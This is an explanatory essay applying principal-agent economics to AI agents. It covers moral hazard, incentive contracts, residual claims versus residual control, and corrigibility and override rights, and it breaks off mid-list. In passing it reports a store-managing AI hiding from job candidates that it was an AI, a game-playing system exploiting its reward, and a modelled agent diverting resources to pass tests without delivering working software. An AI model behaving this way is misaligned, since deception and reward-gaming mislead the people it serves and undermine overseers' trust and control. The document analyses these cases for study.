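# Why making an AI agent the residual claimant transfers control as well as risk

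## Delegating work to an agent whose actions cannot be observed

Agency theory is the economics of delegation. One party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose choices then affect them both. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called the relationship "a pervasive fact of economic life" and found it not only in ordinary employment but also between patient and physician, stockholders and management, landlord and tenant farmer, and society and a polluter. In the simplest version, the principal's only instrument is a rule, set before the agent acts, that makes the agent's fee depend on whatever the principal will be able to observe afterwards.

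A shop owner who lives in another city employs a manager, who decides what to stock, how to treat customers and how hard to chase a late supplier. The owner sees little beyond the monthly takings, and cannot tell from those whether a bad month was due to neglect or rain. Economists call this problem hidden action or moral hazard, a term borrowed from insurance. It requires both of the conditions that Arrow set out: the principal, here the owner, cannot observe the action directly, and the result depends partly on chance. Without chance, the owner could infer the manager's effort from the takings. The definition in CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* also covers actions that a court could not verify, so an owner who has seen the manager dozing at the counter may still be unable to enforce a clause against it.

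Economists measure the damage against the first-best, the outcome the owner and manager would choose if the owner could observe the manager's conduct and enforce it at no cost. In the first-best, the manager works less hard than possible, because care takes time and trouble, and beyond some point more of it would burden the manager more than it would add to the shop's income.

### Fixed wages, bonuses and luck

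Suppose the shop brings in $12,000 in a good month and $4,000 in a bad one, before the manager's pay. Three months in four are good if the manager is careful, but only one in four if the manager is slack, so care raises average monthly income from $6,000 to $10,000. A fixed wage gives the manager no financial reason to be careful, because care takes effort and the pay is the same either way. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the same point with a goldmine, where the employer sees whether the miner brings up $2,000 or $500 of gold but not how hard the miner dug. Pride, professional ethics and the fear of dismissal also keep people working, and Arrow counted the theory's narrow focus on money payments among its limitations.

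The obvious remedy, paying the manager more in good months, exposes the manager to luck, which most people dislike. A risk-averse person would rather have $3,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000 or $4,000, while a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, would be indifferent. The standard model in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Bengt Holmström's 2016 Nobel prize lecture on contracts, has a risk-neutral principal and an agent who is in general risk-averse. This assumption fits an owner with many investments and a manager whose rent depends on this one wage.

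An invented example shows what the exposure costs. The manager's satisfaction from pay equals its square root, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. Taking care reduces that satisfaction by 10 units, and the manager's next-best job offers 50. If the owner could see and enforce care, a flat $3,600 would be enough, because its square root is 60 and subtracting 10 leaves 50. When the owner cannot see it, pay has to differ between good and bad months. Care raises the chance of a good month from a quarter to three quarters, so the two payments must be 20 units of satisfaction apart to make up for the 10 units lost. The cheapest pair that does this and still keeps the manager from leaving is $4,225 for a good month and $2,025 for a bad one, whose square roots are 65 and 45.

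| Arrangement | Pay in a good month | Pay in a bad month | Manager's conduct | Average pay | Owner's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, conduct hidden | $2,500 | $2,500 | Slack | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Flat wage, care enforced (first-best) | $3,600 | $3,600 | Careful | $3,600 | $6,400 |
| Higher pay in good months, conduct hidden | $4,225 | $2,025 | Careful | $3,675 | $6,325 |

The last arrangement costs the owner $75 a month more than the first-best, but the manager is no better off, because the extra money only compensates for the risk. This extra cost grows quickly as results reveal less about how the manager behaved. If a slack manager had good months half the time, the two payments would have to be $4,900 and $900, and the extra cost would be $300. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) states the general result that pay should depend less on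 performance when effort is harder to observe.

The owner has designed the contract to make care worth the manager's while, and so knows even in a bad month that the manager was careful. As Holmström points out, the owner has nothing left to infer from the result. The careful manager still takes home $2,025 one month in four, because a promise to overlook bad luck would remove the reason for care. The owner can, however, filter out some of the luck. Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that any further signal is worth using if it carries additional information about what the agent did. If every shop on the street had a poor month, the manager's own poor month is weaker evidence of how careful the manager was.

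Arrow's tenant farmer is an older example of the same trade-off. A tenant who pays a fixed rent has the strongest reason to work, because the tenant keeps all of any extra harvest, but also bears all the risks of weather and price. A tenant too poor to bear those risks shares the crop with the landlord instead.

Apart from luck, another problem with paying for results is that takings are an incomplete record of what the owner wants. A manager on a large monthly bonus may let the shop's reputation slide, much as teachers whose salaries depend on test scores may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking. Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed such jobs in 1991 and found that weak incentives, or even a fixed salary, can be best when some of the work is hard to measure. After 25 years on the subject, Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be "very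 dysfunctional". That is a reason for caution about making the agent the residual claimant, which is the strongest such incentive.

### An AI system in the manager's place

An AI system has managed a real shop since April 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safety startup Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave a system named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The startup told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on a model from the AI company Anthropic, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

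Luna occupies the agent's position, but its goals have a different origin from a human manager's. A human manager comes to the job with wants of their own, and pay works because it appeals to them. The developer of an AI system tries to shape what the system wants, which no shop owner can do with an employee. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls this a "seemingly critical difference". In principle, the system shares its designer's goal and needs no incentive to behave well.

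Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replied that a system learns its goal from the reward its designer wrote down, which is seldom exactly what the designer meant. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it earned. The system learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that people cannot write contracts covering every contingency. Designers fail to foresee some situations, and they cannot translate everything they value into a reward that a machine can learn from. Once a system begins training on a faulty reward, its goal differs from the designer's, and the designer faces something close to the shop owner's problem. The difference between AI systems and employees therefore changes the source of the conflict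 of interest and gives developers a tool that employers lack, but it does not guarantee that the conflict is absent.

Another reason the theory can apply to AI systems is that they act with discretion. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) distinguishes systems that produce text or images on request from systems that can plan how to reach a goal and carry out the plan with other software. Its example is a user who tells such a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform. The instruction leaves open which platform to use, which methods are acceptable and when to ask for consent. Luna's instructions left similar gaps. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that Luna did not initially tell job candidates it was an AI and disclosed this only when cornered, for instance by a candidate who asked it to turn on its camera.

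Checking what AI agents do also takes time or money. People delegate programming to AI systems so that they don't have to review every line. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, give a case that closely resembles the slack manager. A user asks for a summary of medical records, and the service passes the request to one of several models, some cheaper and weaker than others. The user sees the summary but not which model wrote it. Checking the quality usually means paying for a second AI system, whose judgement is noisy. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues that used a two-stage contract to address this. Long answers earned a flat $0.03. Short ones were compared with a stronger model's own answer, and earned $0.47 if they compared well. The user did 14% better than under the best simpler contract. The calculation used data on models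 that are now old and assumed an agent that maximises money, so it is evidence about how to design such a contract, not about how an AI system would respond to one.

Researchers disagree about whether payment affects an AI system's behaviour. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how a system does its task. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think it is useful to model the agent as maximising money, but concede that an AI system's response to incentives depends on its training, and that their assumption partly conflates the system with the company selling it. The company does respond to prices, but it may also be serving someone other than the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests an AI agent may quietly put ahead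 of the user's.

A share of profit also doesn't remedy every kind of failure. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff and then lost track of it, while one worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually had to tell Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Nothing in Stan's account suggests that Luna was avoiding effort, as a slack human manager might, and it is hard to see how a bonus would have improved its memory.

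Even a system that gives profit its full weight may misuse the firm's resources. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) models an AI agent that divides a firm's computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without delivering the software that the owner wanted. The agent values the firm's expected profit plus a score from the unauthorised task, so it diverts capacity until the profit lost on the next unit equals the gain in score. The owner knows this but cannot prevent it. Unlike the slack manager in the shop example, who only wanted an easier life, this agent has another use for the firm's resources. Pinter assumes these aims and does not measure them in any real system.

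### Shaping the aims and keeping the power to stop

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the relevant people want. Those people include the developer, the user and others affected by the system's conduct. If alignment were perfect and everyone knew it, the agency problem would disappear, because a manager who wanted exactly what the owner wanted would need no incentive.

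Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition not to resist when people try to stop or correct it. It is a fallback in case alignment has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe corrigibility research as an effort to make systems give their own shutdown or modification the same value that people give it, or at least be indifferent to it.

The override right is people's right to stop, correct, retrain or replace an AI system. It differs from corrigibility, which is the system's willingness to let them do so. People may hold the right over a system that evades it in practice, and a perfectly docile system may operate where nobody is entitled to switch it off. Andon Labs kept a good deal of authority over Luna's shop. It formally employs all the staff, and when Luna recommended dismissing the worker who had been late, people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

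The textbook cure for hidden action needs no such supervision. Holmström notes that if the manager is risk-neutral, the owner can rent out the business for a fixed sum. The manager keeps everything above that sum and so chooses first-best effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a related remedy for a manager who can divert profits, which is to let the manager own the firm, since an owner "can freely decide how to run the firm". Ownership ordinarily means both the right to the income and the right to decide, and few people would think to separate the two for a human shopkeeper. But an AI manager may have aims that its developer never intended, and the power to stop it may be the only protection left. It therefore matters whether making the AI the owner would also hand over that power.

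## How selling the firm to the agent produces first-best effort

In the model in Holmström's Nobel lecture, the agent chooses a level of effort, e, that the principal cannot see, and c(e) measures the time and trouble this takes the agent. Effort and luck determine a result, x, in money, which both parties see. They agree beforehand on a pay rule, s(x), that sets the agent's pay for every possible result, and the principal keeps the rest, x − s(x).

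The principal looks for the pay rule that leaves the principal the most money on average, subject to two constraints. Under the participation constraint, the agent must expect to do at least as well as in the next-best job, or the agent will refuse the contract. Under the incentive constraint, the principal can count only on the effort that the agent would choose out of self-interest under the pay rule. Without the incentive constraint, the parties would settle on first-best effort, the level at which average income minus c(e) is largest.

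Now let the agent pay a fixed price F and keep all the income, so that s(x) = x − F. A risk-neutral agent chooses e to maximise

average income at e − c(e) − F.

The price F is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice of effort. The rest of the expression is average income minus the cost of effort, which first-best effort maximizes by definition. The agent therefore chooses first-best effort with nobody watching. Holmström sets F at the most the agent would accept, which is average income at first-best effort minus the cost of that effort and whatever the agent could earn elsewhere. A lower price would leave the agent better off but would not change how hard the agent works.

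Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, proved the stronger result that the owner gains nothing from being able to watch a risk-neutral agent. Under any contract, even one that bases pay on the agent's conduct and on luck as well as on the result, the owner receives some average amount. If the owner instead sells the firm to the agent for that amount, the owner gets it for certain, which is at least as good. The agent can carry on as before for the same average reward, and may find something better to do. Neither party therefore loses by giving up the supervision in the old contract. With one further assumption about how the agent weighs money against effort, the proof also covers an agent who learns about conditions before acting, such as a shopkeeper who sees the weather forecast before deciding how much to stock.

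### A project that earns 200 or nothing

To see the size of these effects, suppose a project earns 200 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Effort e gives a success chance of e/20, so each unit of effort adds 10 to average revenue. Effort costs the agent e²/2, so at level e a little more effort costs e per unit. More effort is worth its cost until e reaches 10, where the project succeeds half the time, average revenue is 100, the effort costs 50, and the surplus is 50. For simplicity, the agent's next-best job is worth zero.

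On a fixed wage, the agent gains nothing from effort and makes none. With a half share of revenue, the agent keeps 5 of the 10 that each unit of effort adds, and stops at effort 5. In general, an agent with share a chooses effort 10a, which brings in 100a and costs 50a², so the surplus is 100a − 50a².

| Agent's share | Effort | Chance of success | Average revenue | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
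| 0 (fixed wage) | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 45% | 90 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| 1 (sale) | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Giving the agent the first half of the income produces three quarters of the possible surplus, while giving it the last tenth adds only 0.5. The last tenth adds so little because, near first-best effort, an extra unit of work costs the agent almost as much as it brings in.

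A price of 50 gives the whole surplus to the seller, who receives 50 for certain. The buyer breaks even on average, because the 100 of revenue covers the price of 50 and the 50 of effort. In any one attempt, though, the buyer either gains 150 in cash or loses 50. At a price of 30, the buyer would work just as hard and keep 20 of the surplus.

In this project, no contract that exposes the agent to less risk than a sale produces first-best effort. If the agent earns d more after a success than after a failure, a unit of effort raises its average pay by d/20. First-best effort requires that increase to be 10, so d must be 200. The agent therefore has to bear the entire difference between success and failure, even if the contract isn't called a sale.

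In other projects, the owner can get first-best effort and keep the residual claim. Holmström points out that when luck plays no part, the owner can pay a fixed wage if the result reaches the first-best level and nothing if it doesn't. A fixed wage can also work when luck has a known limit. For instance, if luck can only add to the result, then a result below what first-best effort alone would produce proves that the agent slacked, and the owner can punish it severely.

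### The price of making the agent bear risk

A buyer who dislikes risk would not pay 50 for this project. Shavell (1979) explains in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* that the best payment schedule depends on how both parties feel about risk.

The trade-off between risk and incentives is easiest to calculate with a different kind of luck. Let the project earn 10e plus a random amount that follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with an average of zero and a variance of v. The agent receives a share a of the income plus a fixed sum b, which is negative if the agent pays for the share. Holmström uses a standard form of risk aversion in which risky pay is worth its average minus half its variance times r, a number that measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The variance of the agent's pay is a²v, so the contract is worth

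10ae + b − e²/2 − ra²v/2

to the agent. The last term does not depend on effort, so the agent still chooses e = 10a. The principal expects 10(1 − a)e − b. Adding the two together cancels b and leaves a joint surplus of

100a − 50a² − ra²v/2.

Increasing the agent's share, a, adds to this at a rate of 100 − 100a through extra effort and subtracts from it at a rate of rav through extra risk. The best share is a = 100/(100 + rv), where the two rates are equal. It equals 1 only if the agent does not mind risk or there is no risk. Otherwise the agent should hold less than the full claim, and the best share falls as risk aversion or the amount of luck increases.

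| Risk aversion times variance (rv) | Best share | Effort | Surplus at best share | Surplus under a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 8 | 40 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 | −100 |

A coin toss between 200 and nothing has a variance of 10,000. An agent whose risk aversion r is 0.01 would give up 50 to avoid normally distributed noise with that variance. Here rv is 100, and selling the firm to the agent is no better than paying a fixed wage, because the agent works at the first-best level but the loss from bearing the risk equals the entire surplus. If rv were 300, both parties would rather abandon the project than complete the sale.

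Holmström's earlier paper, *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), establishes the loss for a much wider range of pay rules. It leaves out risk-neutral agents, since Harris and Raviv had already solved the problem for them, and shows that with a risk-averse agent the best contract is generally strictly worse than the first-best. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the repairman would receive a flat wage of 1/4 and the machine would run for 1 unit of time on average. When the effort is hidden, the best contract pays 1/16 if the machine breaks down immediately and more the longer it runs. The repairman then works half as hard, the machine lasts half as long on average, and the paper's measure of joint welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16.

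The formula for the best share assumes that pay rises in a straight line with income. This assumption needs defending because the economist James Mirrlees found that, with normally distributed noise, an owner can get arbitrarily close to the first-best by paying a flat wage and imposing a severe penalty for extremely bad results, which are overwhelming evidence of slacking. Holmström regards this as extremely unrealistic. He and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that, under certain conditions, a straight line is best when the agent can see results coming in and adjust. For instance, a salesperson with a monthly target may push sales into the next month once the target is met or out of reach. A constant share removes this temptation because every sale earns the same rate.

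### Losses, disagreements, partners and neighbours

Even a risk-neutral buyer must be able to lose money. Someone with no savings cannot pay 50 in advance or after a failure. Economists call a floor on the agent's losses limited liability, and Holmström (1979) notes that the agent's wealth sets such a floor. According to Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo's *Moral Hazard* (2016), the floor can make the gap between pay for good and bad results too small to induce high effort. When high effort is still possible, the owner may have to pay the agent more than the next-best job would, and this excess is called an agency rent.

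The same difficulty arises in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), which models an agent that answers questions using either a cheap language model or a more capable, expensive one. The agent also chooses how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to use. The customer sees only the quality of the answer and pays the agent a share of its value. If that share is 1, the agent receives the whole surplus, which is the value of the answer minus the computing cost, so it chooses both the model and the number of tokens efficiently. But the contract has no upfront price, so a customer who paid the agent the full value would be left with nothing.

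The customer therefore offers less. If only one model is available and the agent needs at least a quarter share to make running it worthwhile, the customer's best offer is a half. Sreenivas and Larson had simple payoff-maximising programs play both parts, using performance data from real models, and the programs settled on contracts close to the predicted ones.

The parties must also agree on what they are trading. Holmström assumes that they have the same information when they sign, and Harris and Raviv set aside the harder case in which their beliefs differ. Suppose that a success is worth either 200 or 100, with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. If it is worth 100, the agent would choose effort 5, earn a surplus of 12.5 before paying for the project, and therefore pay at most 12.5 for it. The owner could always sell at that price, but does better to ask for 50, which brings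 in 25 on average because the agent accepts half the time. The other half of the time, a worthwhile sale doesn't happen. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, describes how owners can respond to private information by offering a menu of contracts, from which each type of agent picks the one designed for it.

Selling to a team fails for a different reason. If two agents jointly buy two of the original projects, can observe only the combined revenue, and split it equally, each keeps 5 of every 10 that a unit of effort adds. Each therefore chooses effort 5, and together they produce a surplus of 75 instead of 100. Unequal shares would not solve the problem. Border explains in *Moral hazard in teams* that efficient effort requires each partner to keep all of any extra income, but two people cannot both keep all of the same dollar. Border adds that this argument covers only smooth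 sharing rules, and that ruling out the rest takes a further proof. Georgiadis credits a 1982 paper by Holmström with the general result that when a contract can depend only on joint output, no way of dividing that output among the team produces efficient effort.

First-best effort is best only for the two parties to the contract. Suppose each unit of effort does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. The buyer ignores the damage and still chooses effort 10, which gives the parties a surplus of 50 but costs the neighbours 40, for a net gain of 10. Effort 6 would have produced a net gain of 18, and even an agent with a half share, who chooses effort 5, would have produced 17.5. The weaker incentive is better for society here because a sale gives the agent more reason to earn income but no more reason to avoid harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a similar condition for markets as a whole: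 private trade is sure to produce an efficient outcome only if people can also trade in its effects on third parties. Holmström suspects that this kind of pressure contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, since BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive and safety was harder to measure than successful drilling.

Finally, the agent must receive the project's real income, not just a payment based on reported results. Branch managers at the American bank Wells Fargo had strong incentives to sell extra products, and some opened accounts for customers without telling them. According to Holmström, the accounts earned the bank $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Suppose the agent in the running example can inflate reported revenue at the same cost as earning it. An agent who receives all of the reported revenue puts effort 10 into real work and another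 10 into inflating the figures. Each costs 50, so together they use up the 100 of real revenue. A half share would leave a surplus of 25. Someone who bought the project outright would have no reason to inflate its accounts, unless doing so could help them deceive a lender or a later buyer.

### Who decides anything else

These conditions all concern money and information, not authority. Once the parties have signed, the only decision left in the model is the agent's choice of effort. Holmström warns against taking the word "effort" literally, and Sreenivas and Larson's agent chooses a technology as well as how much to use it, but in both models the principal has nothing more to decide. Harris and Raviv explicitly assume that the principal does nothing that could affect the result, apart from possibly supervising the agent.

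Real owners keep making decisions after they hire someone. They may change the product, refuse to pay for new equipment, replace the manager or close the business. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) observed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that standard agency models could not deal effectively with who should own assets, how to design jobs or how to allocate authority.

The pay rule from the example, s(x) = x − 50, therefore fits two different arrangements. In one, the agent holds legal title to the project and may run it, sell it or shut it down. In the other, the owner keeps the title and the power to dismiss the agent, and only promises to pay by that formula. The model predicts the same effort and surplus for both because it contains no event in which the owner would use that power. An agent about to pay 50 for the income would still care which arrangement applied, because under the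 second the owner could close the project the next day.

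## The right to the income and the right to decide

The word "ownership" can mean either the right to what an asset earns or the right to decide what happens to it.

The right to the income is the residual claim. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) points out that most people who deal with a firm receive either a fixed payment or one tied to a measure of their performance. The residual claimants have contracted to receive the difference between the firm's uncertain inflows and these promised payments, and so they bear the risk.

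The shop in the earlier example took in $12,000 in a good month and $4,000 in a bad one. An owner who pays the manager a flat $3,600 is left with $8,400 or $400. If the manager instead rents the shop for $6,400 a month, the residual claim moves from the owner to the manager. The owner's income is then fixed, and the manager has $5,600 left after a good month but is $2,400 short after a bad one.

This definition doesn't specify who makes the firm's decisions. Fama and Jensen add that the other parties, in return for their promised pay, usually agree to let the firm use what they contribute for the residual claimants' benefit. That makes the claimants the firm's intended beneficiaries, but someone else can still make the decisions.

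### Decisions that the contract leaves open

A contract can grant specific rights over an asset, but listing every right for every circumstance would cost too much, so somebody must hold the rights that the contract leaves out. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call these the residual rights of control and define ownership as their purchase. The owner can therefore decide anything about the asset, except where the owner has signed a right away or a government or other party has taken it by force.

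In Grossman and Hart's example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book, and the contract doesn't cover a second print run. The publisher then learns that another run would be profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print it, so a printer who owns the press makes the decision even though the publisher bears the risk of how well the book sells. Grossman and Hart use "residual" to mean leftover decisions, while Fama and Jensen use it to mean leftover money.

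The right to decide is worth money. Suppose the second run would bring the publisher 30 and cost 10 in paper, ink and labour, for a gain of 20. Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the facts by this stage and can bargain at no cost, so the run goes ahead whoever owns the press. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and if the two split the gain equally, the publisher pays 20 and each side is 10 better off. A publisher who owned the press would pay only the 10 that the run costs and keep the whole gain of 20.

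The split affects what the parties do beforehand. Suppose there would be demand for a second run only if the publisher first spent 15 on advertising. A publisher who expected to gain 10 from the run would not advertise, but one who owned the press would. However, a printer who no longer owned the press would have less reason to invest in making it work well. Grossman and Hart argue that any transfer of control has this drawback, so one firm should buy another only if gaining control improves the buyer's management more than losing it harms the seller's.

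Their formal model separates the benefits from the decisions. Two managers each make an investment, a₁ and a₂, soon after signing a contract. Later, somebody chooses q₁ and q₂, which represent how each firm's assets are used. Each manager receives a benefit, B₁ or B₂, that depends on that manager's own investment and on both later decisions. The benefits are private, such as perquisites or saved effort, and never appear in the accounts, so no contract can transfer them. The contract can only allocate the right to choose q₁ and q₂. If manager 1 buys firm 2, manager 1 chooses both, and manager 2 still receives B₂.

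The same separation is possible with ordinary pay. Grossman and Hart compare two people who sell insurance on commission, an employee and an independent agent who owns the client list. Their pay could be identical, but only the independent agent decides what happens to the list. Grossman and Hart also consider a firm that buys its supplier, keeps the former owner on as manager and promises the manager all of the supplier's profit. The manager then has the whole residual claim, while the buyer has all the residual control. They argue that the manager's incentives may still suffer, because the buyer cannot commit to interfering only selectively.

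Some economists, including Foss and Foss (1999) in *Understanding Ownership*, criticise defining ownership solely as residual rights of control. Taken strictly, this definition implies that a shareholder with no votes owns no part of the company, however large their claim on the profits. The disagreement is partly about wording, and it matters less once each right has its own name.

### Why owners usually have both

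In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave an influential account of why the two rights go together. They imagined two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each man lifted, so each is tempted to let the other do the work. A specialist could watch them but might be lazy too, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the specialist keep whatever is left after paying the others.

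In their account, the owner of a classical firm holds a bundle of rights: to keep the residual income, to observe how the team's members work, to be the one party who has a contract with every member, to change who is on the team, and to sell this position. The residual claim gives the owner a reason to watch closely, and the rights to observe and dismiss make the watching useful. An owner who can sell the position also profits from improvements that will pay off only after the owner has left.

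Alchian and Demsetz denied that this bundle gives an employer any special authority. In their view, an employer can dismiss a worker only in the sense that a shopper can dismiss a grocer, by ceasing to trade. Grossman and Hart's definition suggests that the two cases differ, because a shopper who goes elsewhere has no say over the grocer's shelves, while an employer who dismisses a worker keeps the tools, the premises and the client list, and can give them to a replacement.

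In their 1992 textbook *Economics, Organization and Management*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argue that ownership creates incentives because it combines residual returns with residual control. Someone who owns and drives a car decides when to change the oil, pays for each change, and loses resale value if the car goes without one. A weekend renter decides how roughly to drive the car but bears little of the cost of the wear. An investor with a share of the rental company's profits bears some of that cost but has no say in how anyone drives.

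Fama and Jensen explain when firms join the two rights and when they split them. They distinguish "decision management", which is proposing a decision and carrying it out, from "decision control", which is approving the decision, checking the performance of those involved, and rewarding them accordingly. In a small business, one or a few people often have all the relevant knowledge, so it is efficient for them to do both. Outside investors would then have little protection, so the people who decide usually hold the residual claims themselves.

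That solution has drawbacks. The firm must choose its decision makers for their wealth and willingness to bear risk as well as for their skill. Because those people have so much of their money in one place, they may also turn down risky investments that would lower the firm's costs. In large organisations, where knowledge and risk are spread across many people, Fama and Jensen find instead that managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions, and that other people approve and check what they do.

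Luna's shop followed the second pattern when Luna proposed a dismissal and people at Andon Labs approved it. Luna made and carried out the decisions about prices and stock, while Andon Labs took the profit or loss.

### The four combinations

If the two rights are separate, a person should be able to hold both, either one, or neither.

| | Right to decide | No right to decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to the residual income** | Owner-operator | Public shareholder in Anthropic |
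| **No right to the residual income** | Trustee of a foundation | Salaried employee |

An owner-operator, such as a shopkeeper who runs the business and keeps the profit, holds both rights, though neither is complete. Grossman and Hart note that the owner of a machine may need a lender's permission to sell it if it is collateral for a loan. The lender may also carry some of the risk, because a bankrupt shopkeeper cannot repay the whole loan. But the shopkeeper decides any question that the loan agreement and the law do not cover and, while the business is solvent, gains or loses from the decision.

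Ordinary shareholders have some control as well as a right to the income. According to Fama and Jensen, shareholders in large corporations delegate most decisions to a board but generally keep the right to vote on its membership, on mergers and on new share issues. An outsider who thinks the managers are doing badly can also buy enough shares to replace them.

Anthropic's shareholders have much less power. The company set out five classes of stock in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026) describes who holds these classes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

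| Class | Main holders | Claim to income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires them |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
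| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

In a filing Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The usual threat of a takeover is also missing, because someone who bought every Class A share would still have fewer votes than the single Class F share and could not remove the directors the trust chose.

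The people in control also do not have to maximise the shareholders' income. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct and against a stated public purpose. That purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders therefore have a claim to the residual income, but other people decide how much income to pursue.

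Anthropic kept the same structure in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered 825 million Class A shares. Investors bought them anyway. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened 34% above the offer price on November 19. A claim to income can evidently be worth a great deal to people who have almost no say in how the firm earns it.

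The public shareholders could still gain some control. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then decide most of what comes to a general vote, though the trust would still elect most of the board. Shareholders also fully control their own shares and can sell them whenever they like. But the right to decide always concerns a particular asset, and controlling a share does not give a shareholder control of the company's computers.

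Foundations and other nonprofits are the opposite case, in which trustees have control but no right to the income. In Fama and Jensen's terms, a nonprofit has no residual claims, because nobody has a right to its surplus that they could sell. Donors prefer this because they fear that residual claimants would take the donations for themselves. The trustees choose and monitor the people who run the organisation, and can dismiss them, but generally serve without pay. Fama and Jensen observe that trustees are often substantial donors themselves, which reassures other donors that they take the job seriously.

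Risk remains even when no one holds the residual claim. If a foundation's investments do badly, it makes fewer grants, and the people who would have received them bear the loss. Trustees may get personal benefits from their position, such as prestige or the chance to favour causes they like. These resemble the private benefits in Grossman and Hart's model, but the trustees still have no right to the surplus.

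Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares also carry votes without income. The trustees who control the Class T share are a fairly good example, although their power has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left.

The co-founders are a mixed case because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million, and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company. On those figures, the seven together have roughly a tenth of the claim to income and just over half of the general vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their combined claim to income to about 2% but leave their votes unchanged.

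Salaried employees have neither right. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, observes that employees rarely own the assets they work with and contribute only their skills and knowledge (human capital). Many have wide discretion, as the shop manager does over stock and staff, but the owner granted it and can withdraw it. Employees also bear some risk, since a failing firm may dismiss them, and a bonus gives them a small share in the results. They do control their own labour, which they can take to another employer.

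Luna belongs with the salaried employees, as would the AI manager of any company that people still owned. Unlike those employees, however, Luna does not control its own labour. Andon Labs decides whether Luna keeps running the shop, and Anthropic controls the underlying model. The override right applies to the AI system, whereas a sale of the shop would transfer rights over the lease, the stock and the bank account. Someone could therefore give an AI system both the profit and the final say over the shop while people kept the legal right to retrain it or switch it off.

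Real people occupy all four positions, so neither right includes the other by definition, and any claim that holding one leads to holding the other needs an argument about incentives. Alchian and Demsetz and Fama and Jensen mostly begin their arguments for joining the rights with control. Somebody is already going to monitor the team or make the firm's decisions, and receives the residual income as a reason to do it well. Selling the firm to an AI agent would begin with the income instead. Whether the agent must also have control depends on how much it would suffer if it bore every gain and loss while somebody else could still make the decisions.

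## Why a full claim to income tends to bring control with it

The standard agency model leaves out whatever the principal decides after signing the contract. The argument that control should go with the income starts from those decisions. It has four premises:

1. The income from an asset depends partly on decisions that no contract can list in advance.
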